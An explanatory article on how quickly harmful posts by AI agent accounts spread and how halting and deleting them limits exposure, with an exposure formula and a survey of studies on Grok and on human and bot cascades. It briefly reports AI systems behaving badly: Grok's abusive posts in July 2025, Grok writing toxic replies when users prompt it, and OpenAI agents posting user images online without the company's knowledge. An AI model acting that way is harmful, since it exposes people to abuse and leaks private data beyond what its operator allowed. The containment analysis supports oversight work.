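# How fast harmful posts by AI agent accounts spread, and how they are contained

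## What a containment window is and how exposure builds up

An agent account is a social media account whose posts an AI system writes and publishes without a person approving each one. One of the best known belongs to Grok, a chatbot that xAI introduced in 2023 and built into the social network X in December 2024. Users tag it in a public thread, mostly to look something up, check a claim or carry on a debate, and its reply appears in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) points out that people use the model and spread its output in the same interaction. An abusive reply from an agent account reaches whoever follows the account or the thread, rather than one person as in a private chat, and the account can keep posting such replies all night.

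The damage from an incident depends largely on how long it lasts. The containment window is the time from the first harmful post until the account has stopped producing new ones and those already published are no longer visible. Exposure is the number of views the harmful posts receive, including views of copies where these can be counted.

The operator, the platform and outside authorities can each cut the window short. The operator is the person or company that runs the account and can switch it off. For Grok that is xAI, but many operators are private individuals. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registration ties each agent to a human owner. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* reports that the agents check the site every few hours and decide for themselves whether to post, so the owner may well be asleep when they do. The platform, which hosts the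 account, can suspend it, delete its posts or show them to fewer people. It usually cannot stop the program behind the account, which may continue elsewhere. An outside authority, such as a court or a regulator, normally cannot switch off the account itself and has to order the operator or the platform to act, so its reaction time is added to theirs.

### The three clocks

Detection, halt and removal are all timed from onset, the moment of the first harmful post in an incident. The detection delay ends when someone able to act learns of the problem. The halt is the moment the account stops producing new harmful posts, and removal is the moment the posts already published disappear from view. Suppose an account publishes its first abusive post at 2 a.m. An employee of the operator notices at 9 a.m., shuts the program down at 9:30 and deletes the last of the posts at 3 p.m. The detection delay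 is seven hours, the halt comes after seven and a half hours, and removal comes after thirteen, which is also the length of the containment window.

The vocabulary comes from incident response, the branch of computer security that deals with break-ins and their aftermath. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes containment, "preventing the expansion of an incident", from eradication, which deals with its effects. For a social media account, containment roughly corresponds to halt, and eradication to removal. *AIR* (2026) applies the security terms to AI agents in general, with a framework that builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into the loop in which an agent runs.

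"Containment window" is not yet a standard measure, and the nearest established one, mean time to contain, starts later. The security company Rapid7's *What Is Mean-Time-to-Contain (MTTC)?* defines it as the average time between detecting an incident and containing it. This is a reasonable way to grade a security team but a poor way to estimate harm, because it leaves out the time before detection, which is often longer. For data breaches, SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average of 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it.

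Social media moderation has the same blind spot. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a European Union database to measure how long posts that platforms had classed as illegal stayed online in 2024. The expected delay from posting to removal was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Yet most platforms report that they typically react within 24 hours of a notice, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay falls before anyone detects or flags the content. They cannot tell exactly how much, because the database records when content was published and removed but not when it was detected. They want platforms to report the detection time too.

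An operator can be just as late to find out. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had put images from ChatGPT users on websites without the company's knowledge, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). No social media account was involved, but the timing problem is the same, because a measurement that starts at detection would leave out the time before the company knew.

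Halt and removal need to be timed separately, because a single figure for "time to contain" would not show which of the two was late. They have different effects, and different people often carry them out. An operator can stop the program with one command but leave all of its abusive posts up. A platform can delete reported posts one by one while the account keeps writing new ones.

Copies of a harmful post can stay up after the original is removed. On most platforms, a plain repost only points to the original and disappears along with it. But a screenshot, a re-uploaded image, or a repost that carries its own copy of the text belongs to another account, so the agent's operator cannot delete it and the platform has to find it separately. Exposure can therefore keep growing after the containment window for the account's own posts has closed.

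### How exposure adds up

Platforms already have a measure of exposure, which Facebook (2019) calls prevalence. It is the number of views of rule-breaking content as a share of all content views. Prevalence suits a platform as a whole, but it doesn't include time. Estimating how much exposure an hour's delay adds in a single incident requires a formula that does.

Suppose an account makes r harmful posts an hour from onset until the halt S hours later. Each post would eventually get V views if nobody deleted it. Views come quickly at first and then tail off, and a post's half-life is the time it takes to get half of V. If the decline is exponential, a post of age a has received a fraction 1 − e^(−ka) of V, where k = ln 2 / half-life. This fraction is one half after one half-life and three quarters after two.

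Now suppose that someone removes all the posts at once, at R hours, no earlier than the halt. A post from s hours after onset is R − s hours old by then and has had V(1 − e^(−k(R−s))) views. Adding this up over all posts from onset to halt, which means integrating over s from 0 to S and multiplying by r, gives

exposure = rV[S − (e^(−k(R−S)) − e^(−kR))/k]

The first term, rVS, is the exposure the posts would accumulate if they stayed up forever, and the term after the minus sign is the exposure that deletion prevents.

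The worked example assumes that r is 100 posts an hour and V is 500 views. That posting rate is not high for a machine. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) documented coordinated campaigns on Moltbook that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. The assumed half-life is one hour, a little under the median of about 80 minutes that *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) reported for Twitter. The late response comes after 16 hours, which is how long Grok's abusive episode of July 2025 lasted. The last column repeats the calculation for posts with a half-life of one day.

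| Halt | Removal | Views, half-life one hour | Views, half-life one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | never | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 16 hours | 16 hours | about 728,000 | about 159,000 |
| 1 hour | never | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 hour | 16 hours | about 50,000 | about 18,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | about 14,000 | about 700 |

When posts are short-lived, deleting the whole timeline at 16 hours prevents only 9% of the views, while stopping the account after one hour prevents 94%, even if nothing is ever deleted. Each hour sooner that the account is halted prevents rV views, or 50,000 here. Deleting the posts at the moment of the halt prevents at most a further rV/k views, about 72,000 here, however long the account has been running, because the older posts have already received most of their views. The number of views that deletion prevents then halves with each half-life it is delayed.

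Deleting posts quickly does not make up for failing to stop the account. If a platform deleted every post one hour after it appeared but let the account run for 16 hours, each post would still get half the views it would have gotten otherwise, for a total of 400,000. That is eight times as many views as the account's posts would get if the platform stopped the account after one hour and never deleted them.

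In the first hours, doubling the time more than doubles exposure, because there are more posts and each has been up for longer. Stopping new posts and removing existing ones after half an hour would limit the total to about 3,900 views, compared with 14,000 after one hour.

Deletion matters more when posts keep getting views for longer, as the last column of the table shows. With a half-life of a day, deleting everything at 16 hours prevents four fifths of the views. Even then, an account that stops posting after one hour and deletes nothing does less harm than one that posts for 16 hours and then deletes everything.

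Some evidence suggests that real posts behave like this. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) tracked Facebook posts from 2,551 US news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021. Posts gathered 90% of their engagement (likes and other reactions, shares and comments) within 30 hours. An exponential curve through that point has a half-life of about nine hours. It predicts that deleting a post at 21 hours, the median deletion time before the riot, prevents 20% of its engagement. Goldstein and colleagues put the actual figure at 21.2%. The match is partly luck, since deletion times varied widely around the median and engagement is only a stand-in for views. When Facebook removed posts more than 30 hours old after the riot, it prevented 0.6% of their engagement.

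*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, calls this quantity prevented dissemination and estimates it at 24–30% of predicted engagement for removed news posts on Facebook. Edelson concluded in an interview with Northeastern University (2025) that moderation has to run as fast as the algorithm that recommends posts. That is probably right for posts by thousands of unconnected people, which have no common source to turn off. But posts by an agent account share a source that can be stopped without judging individual posts.

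### What the formula leaves out

The exponential curve is used for convenience, and researchers disagree about how well it fits. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found that new views in its data fell off roughly exponentially over several days and did not fit a power law, which has a much longer tail. Pfeffer and colleagues, however, found that new views on Twitter did follow a power law, falling roughly as one over the age of the tweet.

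The choice of curve matters most for late deletion. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) modelled Twitter discussions with a power law and counted the further posts that a harmful post sets off. For tweets on the hashtag #americafirst, half of the direct follow-on posts came within about 14 minutes, yet deletion after 24 hours still avoided 13% of the harmful follow-on posts. Under an exponential curve with the same half-life, almost no follow-on posts would remain to be avoided by then. The 9% in the worked example is therefore better read as a low estimate of what late deletion can prevent.

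Unlike the formula, Schneider and Rizoiu's model accounts for posts that trigger other posts. If each post directly triggers n others on average, and n is below one, the whole cascade (the original post and all its descendants) averages 1/(1 − n) posts. Their typical value of n for #climatescam, a hashtag of climate change denial, was 0.75, which gives an average of four posts per cascade, including the original. The formula can account for reposts that vanish with the original by using a larger V and a longer half-life, but it can't account for new posts by other people, which continue after both halt and removal. Reposts make up a substantial part of what people see. *Cascades* (2017) found that 32% of the tweets shown on Twitter home timelines came from outside the accounts users followed.

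Truong and colleagues simulated resharing directly, on a network of about 10,000 accounts, and deletion appears more effective in their results than in the worked example. It cut exposure by about 95% or more when the average delay was under nine hours, and by about 60% when it was a day. The difference may come from the size of the model's time step. The model takes each account's activity from daily averages, so it appears to advance one day at a time. If so, a post with an average deletion delay of one day has a 63% chance of being deleted at each step, which is close to the 60% reduction in exposure. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing delays of days with delays of weeks than for studying the first few hours, when a tweet gets most of its views.

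Audience size also varies far more between posts than a single V suggests. About half an hour after posting, the tweets in Pfeffer and colleagues' sample had 46 views on average, but the median was 7, nearly one in six had none, and the most viewed had 43,870. If V is the true average, the formula still gives the right total over many incidents, but in any single incident a few posts may largely determine the total. Goldstein and colleagues found that 61 of the 3,843 posts that disappeared from Facebook in the weeks before the riot were viral, and those 61 had drawn 45% of the engagement. The viral posts stayed up for a median of 24 hours, compared with 21 for the rest. Someone who has halted an account and still has a thousand posts to delete should start with the few that are still spreading.

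## How fast posts by people spread

The exposure formula includes how many views a post gets and how quickly they come, both of which depend largely on the audience. Researchers have measured these mostly for posts by people. Their measurements are the baseline for judging an agent account, and they vary a good deal with the platform and with what was counted.

### True and false stories on Twitter

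In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter, in which some 3 million people tweeted or retweeted stories more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. They looked for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking websites, then recorded the verdict on the original tweet's claim and collected all the tweet's retweets. The sample therefore included only cascades that someone had answered with a fact-check. To test whether this skewed the results, they had three students judge 13,240 further cascades about claims that no fact-checker had covered, and got nearly identical results.

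They described each cascade by its size (the number of people in it), its depth (the number of steps from the original tweet to the most distant retweet) and its maximum breadth (the largest number of people at any one step). Suppose three people retweet a post, and two more retweet it from one of those three. The cascade has a size of six, a depth of two and a maximum breadth of three. A fourth measure, structural virality, is the average number of steps between all pairs of people in the cascade, which is 1.93 in this example. It would be 1.67 if all five had retweeted the original directly, and 2.33 if they had passed it along in a single chain.

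False stories scored higher on all four measures. True ones rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. These counts include only accounts that tweeted or retweeted the story, so presumably many more people saw it. Few true stories reached 1,500 people, so the sixfold figure is based on an unusual group of them.

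The accounts that spread false stories do not explain the gap, because they had fewer followers and were newer and less active than those that spread true stories. After controlling for such differences in the original poster's account, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. They suspect that novelty is part of the reason, because the false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, but they do not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

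The main results describe people, because the team ran a bot detector and removed the accounts it flagged before doing the analysis. False stories still spread further and faster than true ones when the team put the bots back, when they dropped every cascade that a bot had started, including the retweets by people, and when they switched to a second detector. Bots sped up the spread of true and false stories by about the same amount, so they cannot account for the gap between the two.

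### Comparing cascades of equal size

Larger cascades are usually deeper and broader too, so cascades that differ in size tend to differ in other measures as well. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, used the same Twitter data to compare true and false cascades of identical sizes, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander gives the example of a true and a false story that each reach 100 people. The false story was more likely to reach that many people, but the two spread in much the same way.

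Size probably also affects the comparison of speeds. A cascade that eventually reaches 50,000 people passes 1,500 early, whereas one that reaches only 1,600 passes it near the end. The larger size of false cascades may therefore explain at least part of the sixfold gap. Juul's lecture slides, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, include speed among the differences that size seems to cause.

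The slides explain the result with a simple model of an epidemic, in which each infected person can infect others until they recover. Infectiousness is the average number of people that one person infects early on. An outbreak of exactly four people always consists of four recoveries and three infections after the first case. Greater infectiousness makes an outbreak more likely to grow beyond four people, but among outbreaks that stop at four, it does not change the odds of any particular pattern of who infected whom. Two diseases that differ only in infectiousness therefore look the same in outbreaks of equal size, and true and false stories behaved like two such diseases. The method can detect other kinds of difference. When Juul and Ugander applied it to petitions, videos, pictures and news stories on Twitter, the differences in shape persisted.

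The comparison does not refute the claim that falsehood spreads further, which matters most for exposure, but it undermines the idea that falsehood spreads in a distinctive pattern. A platform therefore probably cannot pick out false posts by looking for long chains of retweets. Ugander argues that flagging such chains, or demoting accounts with many followers, would slow true stories just as much. He would rather make people less likely to pass falsehoods on, for instance by prompting them to think about accuracy before they share.

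True and false stories may still spread differently when their cascades are the same size. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), which examines individual retweets rather than whole cascades, reports a difference even after controlling for cascade size. Retweets of false stories attracted more retweets of their own, especially further down the chain. Cascades of equal size contain the same number of retweets, so the remaining difference must be in where along the cascade they happen, which has little bearing on how many people share the story.

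Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who got the post from whom. This makes findings about the shape of cascades on Twitter uncertain. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that the potential for error increases as a cascade grows. The number and timing of retweets do not depend on these inferences.

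### A different result on Facebook

Facebook's internal data avoid much of the problem because they record which post a user was looking at when they clicked the share button. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a joint project with Facebook's owner, Meta, used these data to study about a billion posts that US adults shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers had detailed records for the 12.1 million posts that people shared at least 100 times. They also had view counts, which the Twitter studies lacked.

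Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly than other posts, even among cascades of equal size. Vosoughi and colleagues had found that false posts spread faster. The false posts depended on long chains of ordinary users, while other posts spread mainly from Pages, the accounts that celebrities, politicians and brands use to reach an unlimited number of followers.

González-Bailón and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the long chains is Facebook's policy. At the time, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but it did not penalize individual users as much. Moderation may also have contributed to the slow growth, since Facebook could demote a post once fact-checkers rated it false. Researchers cannot use these data to separate the effects of policy and moderation from people's own sharing habits.

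The speed at which people spread false stories varies, so a fair comparison with an agent account needs posts by people on the same platform, under the same moderation rules and preferably in the same weeks.

### Measured half-lives

Cascade studies mostly count the people who pass a post on, so half-lives based on views fit the exposure formula better. Pfeffer and colleagues recorded view counts for about 5,000 tweets, 1,000 times over eleven hours and once more after a day. The median half-life was about 80 minutes, and the mean was 131.6 minutes. In a larger sample, new views came fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average. The median tweet's view count grew 3.75-fold between about 20 minutes and 24 hours after posting, so roughly a quarter of the day's views came in the first 20 minutes.

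Other kinds of post last longer. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) reports a median half-life of six hours. A tenth of the videos had half-lives of three hours or less, and a tenth had half-lives of ten hours or more. Average half-lives by country ranged from 4 to 15 hours. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) examines posts on X that users had corrected with community notes, short explanations that appear under a post once enough raters find them helpful. These posts had a half-life of 5.75 hours, and only 13.5% of the notes appeared within that time.

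| Posts | Measure | Cutoff | Half-life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from random moments of one day | Views | 24 hours | 80 minutes (median) | Pfeffer and colleagues |
| Misleading posts on X | Reposts | 36 hours | 5.75 hours | *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* |
| News videos on YouTube | Views | 24 hours | 6 hours (median) | *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* |

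The two figures for Twitter and X differ by a factor of more than four. One reason may be that reposts and views accumulate at different rates. Another is probably that a misleading post has to attract some attention before anyone writes a note about it, whereas many tweets in a random sample attract almost none.

All three half-lives exclude activity after the cutoff, so they are somewhat too short for the formula. The error is small for most tweets, but about one in 20 tweets in Pfeffer and colleagues' sample gained more than 50% in views between the first day and the third.

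The share of views that deletion prevents, according to the exposure formula, varies widely with the measured half-life used. The account in the worked example is halted after 16 hours. With the half-life of 5.75 hours for misleading posts on X, and treating reposts as a stand-in for views, deleting all its posts at that point prevents about 354,000 of the 800,000 views, or 44%. With the median half-life of a tweet, deletion prevents only 12%.

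### Why averages mislead

Most posts hardly spread, and a few collect most of the views. In the Facebook data, the 1.2% of shared posts that people shared at least 100 times accounted for 54.5% of the views. Even within this group, only 1.6% of posts reached a million views. Views were also concentrated on Twitter, where the most viewed tweet in Pfeffer and colleagues' sample of 21,685 had over 4% of the sample's views after half an hour.

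An average can therefore describe very few actual posts. Audience sizes are also skewed. Facebook Pages had a mean of 17,956 followers but a median of 859, so the mean was about 21 times the audience of a typical Page.

Half-lives have a less obvious version of this problem, because a median gives every post the same weight. Suppose an account has 99 posts that will get 10 views each, with a half-life of one hour, and one post that will get 9,000 views, with a half-life of six hours. After six hours, the popular post still has 4,500 views to come and the other 99 have about 15 in total, but the median half-life of one hour suggests that there are almost no views left to prevent. If widely seen posts generally last longer than obscure ones, the median tweet's half-life of 80 minutes makes a late response look less useful than it is.

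Because views are so unevenly distributed across posts, a high posting rate is more dangerous than the typical post suggests. About 0.5% of the tweets in the sample had more than 1,000 views within half an hour. If posts by the account in the worked example had the same odds, 100 posts in one hour would have a 39% chance of including at least one that reached this level, and 16 hours of posting at that rate would produce eight on average. This estimate is rough, since a post's success depends heavily on who follows the account. Still, an operator who finds seven views on each of a few recent posts has little assurance that the account's other posts have not spread widely.

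### Simple bots before language models

Automated accounts were spreading harmful content well before language models could write their posts. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) studied bots that mostly posted links and retweeted other accounts, though some could also follow and reply to people. The researchers collected 13.6 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017 that linked to articles from 120 websites identified as unreliable by fact-checkers and news organizations. They used a classifier called Botometer to estimate which accounts were bots.

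In a random sample of accounts that had shared such articles, Botometer labelled only 6% as bots, but these had posted 31% of the tweets. Shao and colleagues then looked at which accounts shared the 1,000 most widely spread articles within the first hour. Likely bots made up a larger share of the accounts in the first few seconds than later. The team conjectures that this early burst exposed many people to an article and helped it go viral. The timing alone cannot establish that, because software that watches a website for new articles will tend to be among the first to tweet them whether or not anyone notices.

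People retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. Bots also tended to tag users with large followings, presumably so that those users would share the link. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes.

Shao and colleagues give bots a bigger role than Vosoughi and colleagues did, but the two studies are compatible, because bots can share a lot of unreliable content without being the reason that false stories spread faster than true ones. Shao and colleagues add that the earlier study covered only fact-checked claims and did not consider how bots amplify links that people posted first. Both teams relied on Botometer, so both would have counted any bot it missed as a person.

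Shao and colleagues also simulated removing accounts from the retweet network. Removing likely bots was effective at reducing the spread, but removing the most influential accounts, most of which probably belonged to people, reduced it more.

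## How posts by an AI account spread compared with posts by people

Most of the direct measurements of an agent account's reach are of Grok, because it replies in public threads alongside people. Researchers can therefore compare its posts with human posts that had roughly the same audience.

### Grok and people in the same threads

In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025. They searched for Grok's replies, then followed each thread back through the posts being answered, towards the one that started it.

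They left that first post, the root, out of the comparison. Root posts appear in people's feeds, while replies mostly reach people who open the thread. Grok nearly always replies, so including roots would have compared its replies with the most visible posts by people. In the August to November 2025 sample in *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), the median root post had 39,304 views, and the median Grok reply had 20 after 48 hours.

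With root posts excluded, Migliarini and colleagues found these averages:

| Average per post | People | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Bookmarks | 2.54 | 2.19 |

Averages across threads can mislead, because some threads are far more popular than others. If people tagged Grok mostly in quiet threads, its replies would look unpopular even if they did as well as everyone else's in each thread. The team therefore used a mixed-effects model, which gives every thread its own baseline:

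log(likes + 1) = β₀ + β₁ × Grok + u + ε

Here Grok is 1 for a post by Grok and 0 for a post by a person, u is the thread's baseline, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β₁ is the difference between Grok and people within a thread. It was −0.087 for likes and −0.470 for replies, which means Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread.

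The gap in likes is small. If one post by a person and one by Grok are picked at random from the whole dataset, the chance that the person's post has more likes and the chance that Grok's has more differ by only about 0.6 percentage points. The averages in the table are further apart, probably because a few very popular posts raise them. The 8.3% is approximate because the model adds one to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the percentage applies to likes plus one. For a post with one like, an 8.3% drop in likes plus one is a 17% drop in likes.

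The gap in replies is larger, but the way the team collected threads may have produced much of it. Any post found by tracing a thread upward from a Grok reply has at least one reply. The Grok reply itself may have none, and Mei and colleagues found that 57% of Grok's replies had none. On the model's scale, a post with one reply and a post with none differ by 0.69, which is more than the estimated gap of 0.47.

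People may also have less reason to argue with a machine. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn a personal attack, and none of those relying on Grok had. Fewer insults would mean fewer replies but would have little effect on how many people see the post.

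Reposts and quotes matter more for exposure because they put a post in front of a new audience. Grok roughly matched people on both. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely for reposts and slightly for quotes, so the data do not clearly show a difference in either direction. Migliarini and colleagues did not report within-thread estimates for these two measures. They collected view counts but left them out of the comparison, so the study did not compare exposure directly.

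Their sample probably leans towards busy threads, as they acknowledge. Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in their data but only 0.78 in data from Mei and colleagues, who sampled replies hour by hour in proportion to Grok's activity. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 95% of Grok's replies had no reposts. The near-parity with people may therefore not hold in the quieter threads where Grok posts most of its replies.

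### What people ask Grok to do

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies from March to May 2025. A language model sorted the requests by purpose: 36.6% asked for information, 17.8% asked Grok to verify a claim, 12.5% were for debate and 9.9% were for humor. Only 0.4% were harassment, such as asking Grok to alter a picture to mock someone.

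Mei and colleagues counted a median of about 21,000 posts an hour tagging Grok later that year. At a rate of 0.4%, about 84 of those would be harassing. The harassing category includes insults aimed at Grok itself, and Grok answered only 62% of the posts that tagged it, so 84 is not a count of harmful replies.

The timing of requests to Grok also helps explain why few people see its replies. About 80% of requests came in existing threads, a median of 5.2 hours after the thread began, and Grok then took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer. If views decline exponentially with the median tweet's half-life of 80 minutes, the post that began the thread has had 93% of its views after 5.2 hours. With the half-life of 5.75 hours measured for misleading posts on X, it has had 46%. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Grok's figures are a poor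 guide to how far posts would spread from an agent account that started its own threads, because those posts would not arrive late.

### Toxic replies and the ones that disappeared

Migliarini and colleagues ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of abusive language. Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%: 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insulting and 36 as sexually explicit. The researchers read all the flagged replies and found that Grok was usually playing a character at a user's request or matching the user's hostile tone, and had rarely become abusive unprompted.

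The true rate is probably higher because of survivorship bias: the sample includes only replies that were still online when the researchers collected them, and X may have already removed the worst ones. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of Grok's replies 48 hours after first collecting them, and a spot check suggested that most of the missing replies had disappeared when the user's request was deleted. Users who prompt Grok to write something harmful may therefore be able to remove its reply by deleting their request.

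A small share of toxic posts among the missing replies would change the estimate a lot. If 15% of replies vanish before collection, and 1% of the missing replies and 0.09% of the surviving ones are toxic, the overall rate is about 0.23%, two and a half times the measured rate.

The July data are another reason for caution. Detoxify flagged no threats and no identity attacks (abuse aimed at groups such as an ethnicity or religion), even though the study period includes Grok's abusive episode of July 2025. The abusive posts may have been removed before the team could collect them. The team also sampled about half as many threads that month, and a classifier can miss hateful posts that contain no crude words.

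Toxicity is a narrow measure of harm because a polite reply can be false. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers and found that Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so many of the disagreements may not be Grok's errors. Still, misleading replies are probably far more common than abusive ones.

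### AI-made posts by people

More research examines AI-made content regardless of who posts it, mostly images and videos that people chose to share. This research can show whether audiences react differently to the content, but not what happens when posts go out without a person approving each one.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a community note that raters had found helpful. A language model read the notes and identified 6,024 posts whose notes described the content as AI-generated. These posts did better than other misleading posts on every measure:

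| Advantage of AI-generated posts | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 40% | 12% |
| Likes | 48% | 19% |
| Reposts | 17% | 16% |

The controls cover the post's topic and tone, its apparent believability and harmfulness, the type of media attached, and account characteristics such as follower count. Much of the raw advantage in views and likes therefore reflects other differences between the two groups. For example, AI-generated posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment and more likely to include a picture or video. The accounts that posted them had fewer followers on average, so account size does not explain their success. Believability does not explain it either, since the team's language model rated 77% of them as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others.

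If nobody deletes anything, 12% more views per post has the same effect in the exposure formula as letting an account run 12% longer. Over a 16-hour incident, that is about two extra hours.

Even the 12% may be too high, because the sample includes only posts that someone has written a note about, and widely seen posts attract more notes. Among posts on which people had called Grok, Bobek and colleagues found that those with a note averaged 6.9 million views, while those without averaged under 1 million. If an AI-generated picture from a small account has to spread unusually far before anyone writes a note, the sample will leave out many similar pictures that few people saw.

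In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) extended the period to January 2026 and studied more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts involving misleading images or videos. They included notes that raters had not yet judged helpful, which makes the sample less selective. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month and type of media. The share of AI-generated images among viral image posts was on average 1.56 times their share among all image posts, and the ratio for AI-generated videos was 1.25. Genuine images and videos with misleading captions were slightly under-represented among viral posts, with ratios of 0.91 and 0.97.

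These ratios do not control for topic or account size, and Chrysidis and colleagues excluded deleted posts and posts from accounts that X had suspended. Both studies still find an advantage in the same direction, and it is larger for likes than for reposts. AI-generated videos received their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos. The extra time without a correction might explain some of the AI-generated videos' success.

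The modest advantage of AI-made images does not carry over to an agent account that writes text. Only 13% of the AI-generated posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample had no media attached, compared with 99.9% of Grok's posts in Mei and colleagues' sample. People also help AI-made images spread by choosing which ones to post. Someone might generate twenty pictures and post only the funniest, while an agent account may publish all twenty.

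### Reach per post and total reach

Publishing many posts can still be an effective strategy. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an investigation for the research organization AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI-made content. Their owners use automated tools to produce videos in bulk, see which ones TikTok's algorithm promotes, and make more like them. Between 13 August and 13 September 2025, the accounts published 43,798 posts. Some averaged 11 a day, and one published 70 in a single day. Together the accounts had received more than 4.5 billion views. Their posts included false news reports, racist and antisemitic stereotypes, and sexualized images of girls.

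The investigators found the accounts through TikTok's recommendation feed, which favors accounts that were already succeeding, so the total is a poor guide to how a typical automated account performs. The accounts are also only partly automated, and many may not be agent accounts in the strict sense. But they show how much a post's reach depends on where the platform displays it. TikTok's feed shows videos to people who have never heard of the account, while most of Grok's replies are deep in threads that few people open.

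Grok reaches a large audience because it posts so much. Mei and colleagues counted an average of about 13,000 Grok replies an hour. The mean number of views per reply was 147, seven times the median. Multiplying the mean by the hourly number of replies gives roughly 1.9 million views for each hour of posting. This estimate is rough because the view counts come from English-language threads, while the posting rate covers all languages.

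Most of those views are of harmless replies. If 0.09% of replies are toxic and get average attention, Grok produces about 12 toxic replies an hour, which together get about 1,700 views. A fault that made one reply in ten abusive would raise this to about 1,300 replies and 190,000 views an hour. The account in the worked example generated 50,000 views an hour, although each of its posts got more than three times as many views as a Grok reply.

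The real figure could be higher still, because the estimate assumes that abusive replies get no more attention than ordinary ones. People may well repost or screenshot a chatbot's abuse because a chatbot wrote it. Migliarini and colleagues did not report how much engagement the 366 flagged replies received, so their study can't show whether abusive replies got more attention.

### The missing comparison

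None of these studies measures how fast harmful posts by an agent account spread compared with matched harmful posts by people. The Grok studies count engagement at a single point and mostly cover harmless replies. The studies of AI-generated misinformation compare final totals for content that people posted. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) comes closer. It recorded the time to first repost for misleading and AI-generated images in five Reddit communities, but used it to predict which images would spread, not to compare agents with people.

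A proper comparison would need to capture posts within minutes of publication, before anyone could delete them. Reviewers would label the harmful ones without knowing who wrote them. Each harmful post by an agent account would need a matching post by a person from the same platform and week, with a similar kind of harm, a similar audience and the same place in a thread. Caramancion's study did some of this on a small scale by sampling equal numbers of both kinds of correction for each of five false claims.

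The researchers would also need view counts every few minutes for at least the first day, as Pfeffer and colleagues collected for ordinary tweets, along with the time of any removal. Without removal times, they could mistake moderation for lack of interest. If a platform deletes an agent's post after one hour and a person's after ten, the agent's post will get fewer views even if it was spreading faster. Comparing the two only while both are up avoids this. Counting screenshots and other copies would be harder, but leaving them out would understate the reach of the posts people found most shocking.

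Sample size is another obstacle. Mei and colleagues could collect 500 conversations a day under X's limits for outside developers. If 0.09% of replies are toxic, that sample would include about one toxic reply every two days. Grok's full output would include around 280 a day, enough for a useful comparison within weeks, but X would have to run the study itself or give researchers much wider access.

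## Two chatbot accounts that turned abusive, Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025

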